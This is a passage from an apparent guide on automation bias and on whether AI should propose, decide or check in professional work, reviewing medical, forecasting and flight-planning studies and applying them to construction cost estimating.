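The researchers also looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one DNA sequencing method. If a pathologist puts a sample above the minimum when it is really below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the pathologist switched sides to agree with the system. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of the 560 assessments) overturned a correct judgement.

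An expert could make this mistake without fully accepting the AI's figure. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure a weight of 0.44. Suppose a sample has 20% tumour cells and the pathologist correctly says so, but the AI proposes 40%. With a weight of advice of 0.44, her final estimate is 20 + 0.44 × (40 − 20), or about 29%, which is closer to her first estimate than to the AI's figure but still on the wrong side of the threshold.

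The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so the risk when a correct expert is shown a wrong proposal must be higher. However, the experts never repeated the task without AI. Someone who says 24% one day may say 26% a fortnight later for no particular reason, so AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

The experts gave more weight to good advice than to bad. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. This is encouraging, because a reviewer who can tell good advice from bad should show this pattern. But a second look at the image could also produce some of it, since an expert who reconsidered the sample independently would tend to end up near the AI's figure if the AI was right. A weight of 0.30 on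 worse advice also still moves an estimate 6 points in the wrong direction when the AI's figure is 20 points from the expert's.

Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of overturned correct judgements stayed at 19 out of 280. The average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. Pathologists also seldom work against a countdown. They run short of time because they have too many samples, which may affect them differently.

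### Editing a draft compared with drawing by hand

Neither experiment compares contours an expert edited from a draft with contours the same expert drew from scratch. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues made that comparison in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025), with two radiation oncologists who each had more than ten years' experience. The oncologists first outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, they edited a commercial AI tool's outlines for the same patients. A panel of three other specialists agreed on a reference outline for each patient.

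The researchers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The averages for 25 patients were as follows.

| Organ | AI alone | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, edited AI | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, edited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
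| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Both oncologists improved the AI's outline of the prostate, but neither made it as good as the outlines they drew by hand. The bladder has a clearer edge, and the software's initial outline of it was good. After editing, the bladder outlines were at least as good as the hand-drawn ones. Whether it helps to start from a draft therefore depends on how good the draft is for that organ, and an average over all organs would not show this.

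The first oncologist's edited prostate outline fell 0.19 short of a perfect match, or about 73% of the AI's original shortfall of 0.26, which is similar to the bladder result. But her hand-drawn outline also fell short, by 0.15, so most of the shortfall left after editing would have been there without any AI. The reference was based on expert opinion, so some of the shortfall may be legitimate disagreement rather than error.

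The overlap between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 when they drew by hand to 0.89 when both started from the AI's draft. A hospital that judged the tool by how well its doctors agreed would count this as a success, even though both doctors had moved further from the reference.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have shown automation bias, or may have noticed slight errors in the outlines and left them because they judged that the treatment would not be affected. The latter would be a sensible use of time. To support the second explanation, the researchers made new treatment plans from each set of outlines and found that all of them met the hospital's criteria. However, they appear to have checked each plan against the outline used to make it. A plan can fully cover its outline and still miss part of the prostate if the outline is wrong, so this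 result does not settle whether the edits were good enough.

The comparison is also a small one. It involved two doctors and one AI tool, and the hand drawing always came first.

### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can supply several fluent paragraphs in favour of a wrong diagnosis, which might make its errors more persuasive than a wrong contour or percentage that comes with little argument. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure how physicians respond to such errors.

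*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors. For the other, the researchers had inserted clinically important errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed advice did significantly worse.

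All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. It did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, though it may have helped; there was no untrained group to compare them with. The researchers chose the errors themselves to test the physicians, so it matters less that the model is old and that newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may be help that the group given bad advice missed. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

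Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot's conclusions into their notes. However, the researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial cannot show how many the physicians would have caught.

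### Whether expertise protects

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that experts are susceptible to automation bias too. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies from several areas of medicine in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues summarise that review as finding that this happened in 6–11% of cases, which is close to the 7% they found themselves. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

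Early research mostly blamed automation bias on people having too many tasks at once. Work published in 2017 by David Lyell, Enrico Coiera and colleagues pointed to another cause, the difficulty of checking the output. This would explain why the bias also appears in people who have only one task. It also suggests that expertise protects a reviewer mainly when it makes checking easier. A surveyor who knows how many doors a school of a given size should have can check the door count quickly, but her experience helps less with checking the length of pipe behind the walls.

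*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) makes the strongest case that expertise reduces automation bias. Of the studies it covers, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias also used experts and realistic tasks.

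Ziadeh and Knoche think that motivation explains much of this. Someone paid a small sum per task, with no stake in the answer, has good reason to accept the AI's suggestion and move on, while a doctor with a patient to treat does not. This is plausible, so designers should be wary of alarming results from online workers or from students like those in Skitka's research.

But the specialists who corrected bladder contours, estimated tumour cells and outlined prostates were all working in their own fields, and the software still influenced them considerably. The difference may be partly due to how researchers measure the effect. Most of the systems in the survey predicted a category, such as whether a patient has a particular illness, so the reviewer either agreed or disagreed. A small influence from the AI seldom changes such an answer. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had almost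 as much weight as the expert's own, yet only 7% of the assessments went from right to wrong. A study that recorded only those reversals would have reported a mild effect. The weight is more relevant to a cost estimate, because every pound counts towards the total.

Ease of checking may be another reason. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that when software highlights a tumour in an image or an error in a text, the user can look at it and decide. A user who disagrees with a predicted number has to produce another number, which takes much more knowledge. Correcting an estimate or a contour is closer to producing a new number than to judging a highlight. Some of the studies that found no bias may also have been too small to detect it.

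Motivation could still have affected the results of the experiments with specialists. They may have been less careful than usual because no patient's treatment depended on their answers, but they may just as well have been more careful because they knew researchers would examine every answer and they had no patients waiting.

Experience seems to help professionals correct errors, but not enough to rely on. Guberina and colleagues found that physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left roughly 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected than those with under two years, or a little over 1 mm of a 10 mm error. Those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

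Rosbach and colleagues divided their pathologists into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. Relying on the AI less helps only when the AI is wrong, and the researchers warn that experienced pathologists may also ignore good advice. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. They were also more confident on average with the AI than without it, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has checked enough.

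A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows a larger effect of experience. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The most experienced group was therefore more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right despite a wrong suggestion, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

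When a firm chooses reviewers, individual differences may matter more than seniority. The best and worst physicians in the bladder experiment differed by 0.60 of the original error, several times the difference between the experience groups. Some of that spread is chance, since each physician corrected only 13 segments per algorithm. Even so, a firm would learn more about how much error its surveyors remove by measuring their corrections than by counting their years in the profession.

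## Deciding whether the system should propose, decide or check

Once a firm knows how much error its reviewers remove, it can work out whether their review is worth the cost. Review may make the estimate more accurate, and the licensing board, insurer or client may also require it. As software improves, review does less to improve accuracy, but the liability reasons for it don't change, so designers should consider the two separately.

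### When review pays for itself

Suppose a US contractor uses AI to price packages of work, such as the roofing or wiring for a building. It can put each price straight into its bid or have an estimator review the price first. The better choice depends on six quantities:

- e is the system's error rate, the share of its prices that are wrong
- d is the detection rate, here the share of wrong prices that the estimator finds and corrects
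- L is the average loss from an uncaught error
- f is the share of correct prices that the estimator spoils by changing them
- H is the average loss from a spoiled price
- c is the cost of reviewing one price

The estimator's false alarm rate is usually higher than f, because she may query a correct price, check the drawings and leave it alone.

Without review, the expected loss per price is e·L. With review, the estimator still misses some wrong prices and spoils some correct ones, and the firm pays for her time. The expected cost is then e·(1 − d)·L + (1 − e)·f·H + c. Review pays when this is less than e·L, which simplifies to

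e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·H + c.

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes plus what it costs.

Suppose d is 0.6, L and H are both $50,000, f is 1% and c is $400. If the system gets 5% of prices wrong, review prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $1,500 of loss per price and costs 0.95 × 0.01 × $50,000 + $400 = $875, so it is worthwhile. If the system gets only 1% wrong, review prevents $300 of loss and costs $895. Review breaks even at an error rate of just under 3%, but this threshold changes substantially when the other figures change.

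| Change to the example | Error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.0% |
| Detection rate is 30% instead of 60% | 5.8% |
| Estimator spoils 5% of correct prices instead of 1% | 8.9% |
| Review costs nothing | 1.6% |
| An uncaught error costs $500,000 instead of $50,000 | 0.3% |

Even free review does harm if the system is so accurate that the estimator spoils more prices than she corrects. If reviewers find a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the threshold rises as the system's error rate falls. The last row shows why a firm might sensibly review the price of the structural steel but not the door handles, even if the same tool produced both.

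The condition treats each error as either corrected or missed. If reviewers correct errors only partly, and the loss is proportional to the error, d can be replaced by the share of the error they remove. That share would be 0.3 for the physicians who left 70% of the error in difficult bladder contours.

The condition also compares reviewing the tool's prices only with not reviewing them. At an error rate of 20%, review easily pays for itself ($6,000 against $800), but nearly 9% of the prices are still wrong after it. An estimator who gets 4% of prices wrong when working unaided would do better without the tool, if she had the time.

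### When only liability justifies the review

At an error rate of 1%, each review costs the contractor $595 more than it saves. The firm may have to review prices anyway, because professional duties to review AI output generally do not lapse when the software becomes accurate. The reviews are then worth their cost only if the legal protection is worth at least $595 to the firm for each price reviewed. It may well be, if the alternative is an uninsured claim or an engineer losing her licence.

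But the firm should not present such a review as a safeguard against error, because in this example it raises the share of wrong prices from 1% to about 1.4%.

A firm in this position can try to make the required review cheaper and less harmful. For instance, it could tell estimators to change a price only when they can point to a specific mistake, such as a missed drawing or an out-of-date rate. That should reduce f, but it may also reduce d, because an experienced estimator sometimes knows a price is wrong before she can say why.

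### What happens when people review better or worse systems

Experiments confirm that a person can make an AI system's output less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together did the same task. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

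Hedges' g measures differences in performance in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

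Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design, the same pool of online workers and AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. People alone identified 81% of bird images correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%, 17 percentage points more than the AI alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached 69%, 4 points less than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

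This is awkward for designers, since firms often buy a system because it does something better than their staff. However, comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, because a firm may not know in advance whether the system or its staff will do better.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The successor to this analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 almost entirely different papers. It found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are removed. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by Vaccaro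 and colleagues.

The results varied so much between experiments that designers cannot use the averages to predict how a particular takeoff tool will perform. But the averages are a reason to measure the system alone, the professional alone and the two together before assuming that review helps.

Two findings suggest how people and AI could work together more effectively. In *AutoAnalysis*, they did better when they handled different parts of the task. For a cost estimate, the tool might measure floor areas while the surveyor prices the difficulties of the site. The result is only an association, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the papers in the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence that combinations did somewhat better in experiments where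 participants were told how their decisions had turned out. Estimators seldom get that information promptly.

Medical evidence on language models is still too limited to support many firm conclusions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Across two of them, clinicians using a model scored an average of about 5 percentage points higher on diagnosis and management, but the expected range for a new setting was −32 to +41 points. Three studies that measured time found no overall saving, so designers should not assume that having the system propose an answer will make the work faster.

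### Edits that make a good forecast worse

Demand forecasting provides unusually good evidence on harmful edits. Software produces a statistical forecast for each of a company's products, and staff then change some of the forecasts, for example when they expect a promotion to increase sales. Actual sales soon show whether each change helped.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In three of the companies, judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

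An earlier working paper on this research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures, which may differ slightly from the final ones. At the three manufacturers, downward edits cut the average error from 46.9% of actual sales to 26.6%, while upward edits increased it from 29.1% to 39.6%. At the fourth company, a retailer, upward edits doubled the average error from 32.1% to 64.9%. But the manufacturers' upward edits slightly reduced the median error, so a minority of bad misjudgements probably caused most of the increase in their average error.

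About a third of all edits moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Small upward edits at the retailer did so 64% of the time. Staff edited 19% of all forecasts, so they moved roughly 6–7% of the total the wrong way. This suggests that the 1% in the contractor example could be optimistic, but it doesn't measure f, because a sales forecast is almost never exactly correct and many of these changes may have been minor.

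Unlike many reviewers, these staff could know about promotions and customers that the software had no data on. However, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later reanalysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Their edits typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

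The 2006 paper attributes the poor upward edits partly to staff's optimism about sales. It also cites evidence that people planning an investment tend to underestimate its cost. If estimators behave similarly, the edits to worry about are those that lower a cost estimate, especially when someone wants to win the job. A firm could test this by recording every edit and comparing it with the final cost. If the edits are consistently biased, the firm may be able to correct for this statistically, as Fildes and colleagues did successfully with the edited sales forecasts in 2025.

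### Having the professional draft first

The break-even condition also applies when the surveyor prices the job first and the system checks her work. In that case, e is the surveyor's error rate, d is the share of her errors that she corrects because of the system, and f is the share of her correct items that she makes wrong in response to a false alert. The cost c can be low because she only has to read the alerts, but the main expense is producing the whole estimate first.

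Proposing should therefore be faster, but the one trial here that directly compares the two arrangements found only a small difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. All six were in the group that answered first, though, so excluding them may have made the groups less comparable. The saving could be much larger for a takeoff,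 where producing the draft means measuring hundreds of items.

Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI commented on their answers and 85% when it answered first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The group that saw the AI's answers first did score significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9%. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who anchored on its answers would usually have benefited, but a less accurate system might have reversed the result.

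Checking reduces anchoring because the professional commits to an answer before she sees the system's. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect among people rating products, who were influenced more by an AI summary when they saw it before other users' reviews than after. But a professional who has already drafted an estimate may be reluctant to change it. An audit of an early checking tool in Kenyan clinics found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct and useful feedback (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

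The system can also anchor on the professional's answer. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's own list included all of the physician's three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received her answers first, compared with 3% when it went first. The AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answers but sometimes failed to. A designer can get an independent check by having the software analyse the drawings before it receives the surveyor's estimate, then compare the two.

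A system that only checks can still introduce errors. When the AI commented after the physicians, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That ratio is good, but it would be worse for a system with more false alarms.

Having the system check may help most by preventing omissions. Suppose the software and a surveyor working alone each overlook 20% of the items in a set of drawings. If she drafts first, the software checks her draft, and their oversights are independent, they both miss only 4% of the items. If she works down the software's list instead, she may miss most of the 20% that it left out. In practice their oversights will overlap because both are reading the same incomplete drawings, so the benefit of checking will be smaller.

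Korom and colleagues evaluated a later version of the Kenyan tool across 39,849 patient visits. The tool checked clinicians' notes as they moved from one part of the record to the next, and interrupted them only for serious concerns. Physicians who rated the records found 32% fewer history-taking errors, such as missing details, among clinicians with the tool, along with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which made the underlying model, or for the company that ran the clinics. Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes, since the raters judged care from the written record.

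The developers first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. An estimator who has already told a client the price would probably also find it awkward to change. The developers also found that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if the tool raised too many.

Fewer recorded errors did not lead to measurably better outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 9,691 patients. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The University of Birmingham, which helped to run the trial, says clinicians' notes and decisions improved but short-term outcomes did not change significantly. With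 only about 200 failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Many of the errors a checker prevents would also probably have done little harm. A firm that sets L at the cost of the worst mistake it can remember will therefore overestimate what review is worth.

### Choosing a role for each part of the job

A takeoff tool may measure floors very well but estimate the cost of working on a cramped site very poorly. A designer should therefore divide the job into parts and choose the system's role in each.

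1. **Decide whether the firm can undo a wrong result cheaply.** It can revise an early cost plan next week, but it may be unable to withdraw a bid, and a hospital cannot take back a dose of radiation. If the firm would notice the mistake in time and could easily fix it, the system can decide, provided the law allows this and someone checks a sample.

2. **For results that are hard to undo, estimate the average cost of an error.** Some permanent mistakes are cheap, such as ordering slightly too much paint, and the system can decide these too. Where an error could cost lives or a large part of the firm's profit, a professional should stay in charge.

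3. **Compare the time needed to verify an answer with the time needed to produce one.** A surveyor can quickly compare a door count with the architect's door schedule, so the system can propose the count. To verify an allowance for carrying materials across a difficult site, she has to think through the whole operation herself. In that case she should draft the figure first and have the system check it.

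4. **Where the system proposes, measure how many errors reviewers find and how many correct items they spoil, then apply the break-even condition.** If review pays, compare the errors that remain with those the professional makes unaided, and switch to checking if she does better alone. If review does not pay because the system is rarely wrong, let the system decide, or keep whatever review the law requires and budget for it as a cost of liability. If it does not pay because reviewers find too few of the errors, improve the review or have the professional draft first.

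## When to show the proposal, and how many to show

A designer who wants the system to make proposals must also decide when the reviewer sees each one and whether to show alternatives beside it. In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and their colleagues tested how much these choices matter by having airline pilots plan routes around storms.

### Pilots replanning a flight

When a storm moves or an airport closes, an airliner's crew and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, have to choose a new route. Layton, Smith and McCoy built three versions of a tool for this job (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). All three showed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel for any route.

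With the sketching version, pilots built a route themselves by clicking on one navigation point after another. The second version also let them set the most turbulence and rain they would accept and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The third version searched automatically and showed a route with no forecast turbulence or rain as soon as the case opened, though pilots could still search or sketch for themselves.

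Thirty pilots took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version, and all the pilots worked through the same four cases.

| What the researchers counted | Sketching | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: took a less efficient southern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
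| Case 3: took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: took the shorter northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Case 1, the computer's route was reasonable but ran close to a storm. Most of the pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further away. They had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where they could turn towards their destination, saw how near the storm was and considered that the forecast might be wrong. The pilots who took the computer's route mostly viewed it on the national map and thought it looked fine.

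Case 2 shows the benefit of the computer's help. The southern route used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer because of headwinds. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind display, so they didn't know about the headwinds.

In Case 3, thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The search treated the forecast as certain, and with its strictest settings it produced a route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. It would have found a better route to the west if the pilot had allowed light turbulence and rain.

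### Why the pilots accepted a poor route

The four pilots who accepted the automatic suggestion in Case 3 did not do so blindly. Nine of the ten in their group explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who searched on request. Several worked out a western route and rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes towards the end. They then accepted the computer's route without asking what would happen if the storms moved. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

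Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects: dropping an option as soon as it fails on one criterion. It favours whichever option is already on the screen, because that option remains after the others are dropped. A contractor's planner could reject a different construction sequence because it needs a second crane, then keep the software's sequence without looking for its drawbacks. The strategy can also fail when no proposal is shown. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so by comparing one leg at a time, and never compared east with west.

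The groups were small. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 were statistically significant, but Layton and colleagues give no test for the split of 1, 3 and 4 in Case 3. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows that a gap as large as 1 against 4 would occur about 30% of the time if the two versions made no difference. A longer report for NASA on the same pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, says one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which is the right ratio but depends on a difference of three people.

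The researchers ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, reported separately in Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993). *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) discusses 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. It concludes that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can affect how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. Because the numbers match those of the two earlier experiments, the paper probably combines their evidence rather than independently confirming it.

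A current flight-planning tool might handle an uncertain forecast better than this one did. The pilots' reasoning is more likely to apply to other planning work than the exact counts are.

### Asking for the reviewer's own estimate first

The sketchers in Case 1 considered the forecast more carefully because the tool made them do some of the planning. Designers can aim for the same effect with cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that the person has to think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

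One form of cognitive forcing requires the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the system's. This limits anchoring, as does having the system only check her work, and makes any disagreement between the two answers obvious.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show the AI's results with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

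Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time when they saw its results immediately and 89% of the time when they answered first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most images, and radiologists usually agreed with the AI about the absent findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% of the time if they answered first.

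Answering before seeing the AI's results did not improve the radiologists' overall accuracy, which was 90%, compared with 91% for those who saw the results immediately and 94% for the AI alone. For findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree, radiologists who answered first were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The experiment was too small to measure these differences reliably.

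The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, which was about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. They seem to have avoided some of the AI's mistakes mainly by ignoring it, which is a poor strategy when the AI is more accurate than they are. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion after a disagreement. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they asked for one 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

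Users may also like this arrangement less. The radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, although with so few people this difference could be chance. They also rated the AI lower for speeding up their work, even though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

The physicians in the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues were much more willing to revise their answers. Of the 43 who answered first, 14 wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required text, but all 14 changed some of their answers. Among those who answered first, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, compared with 96% of those who saw the AI's answers first.

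The design of the second step may explain some of this. The physicians received a written comparison of their answers with the AI's, showing where the two agreed and disagreed, and then had to revise or keep their answers. The radiologists received only the AI's flags and confidence scores. Designers who have reviewers answer first should therefore probably show them where their answers differ from the AI's and ask them to respond to the differences. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, and the physicians' AI was accurate enough that they had relatively few bad suggestions to resist.

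Before she sees the proposal, a surveyor could write down a rough figure for each package of work, such as drainage or roofing, based on similar buildings, instead of measuring the whole takeoff. At three minutes each, 12 packages would add 36 minutes. The software could then rank the packages by how far its price differs from hers. She would also have a record of her independent opinion, which might help her in a dispute if judges think like the mock jurors. However, none of these experiments tested rough estimates. With a rough figure, she might notice a missing floor, but she would not notice that the plasterboard was 5% short.

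### Showing the proposal on request or after a delay

A designer can also hide the proposal until the reviewer asks for it, or show it only after a delay. In both cases, the designer hopes the reviewer will form an opinion before seeing the proposal, without having to write it down.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared these two designs with asking for an answer first. The 199 online workers in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestions and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, click a button to see the suggestions, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

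| Ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with no AI did much better still. The three forcing designs showed the AI's proposal at the press of a button, after a delay, or after people had given their own answer. Their results did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one design over another.

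Forcing made almost no difference over all meals, which suggests that it lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. The averages imply that people were correct in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If those rates held for other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. This rough calculation uses rounded figures and treats all mistakes as equally serious. Where following a wrong proposal does far more harm than rejecting a right one, forcing could be worthwhile even with a much more accurate system.

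Case 3 also shows the weakness of showing a proposal only when someone clicks a button. Of the ten pilots who had search on request, only three explored more than one kind of route, and only one opened the wind display, compared with five in each of the other groups. Someone in a hurry can ask for the proposal immediately and be in the same position as someone who saw it automatically. A firm can check for this by recording how long reviewers look at the drawings before they click.

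Delays take up the reviewer's time whether or not she uses them to think. A 30-second delay on each of 400 lines adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes, and a surveyor would probably answer emails while she waited. Thirty seconds is also too short to price a drainage system, though it is long enough to look at a plate of food. If a firm wants to use delays at all, it would make more sense to have one for each large package, so that the surveyor can use it to read the relevant drawings.

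Participants found the forcing designs more complex than an immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), although they were not significantly less willing to use them. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a firm lets its reviewers choose the design they like best, they may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

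Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing may have worsened automation bias in some studies. The results with meals also came from paid online workers, so a firm should test a forcing design with its own reviewers before requiring it.

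### Showing several alternatives

After watching pilots accept the poor route in Case 3, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might ask which route would be safer if the forecast were wrong. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

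In their own results, most pilots with the automatic suggestion had already produced an alternative, and four still chose the poor route. A second option helps only if the reviewer compares both on everything that matters. The display could make that comparison easier by showing the same information for each route, including its distance from any storm, so that a pilot who notices turbulence on one route also sees the danger on the other.

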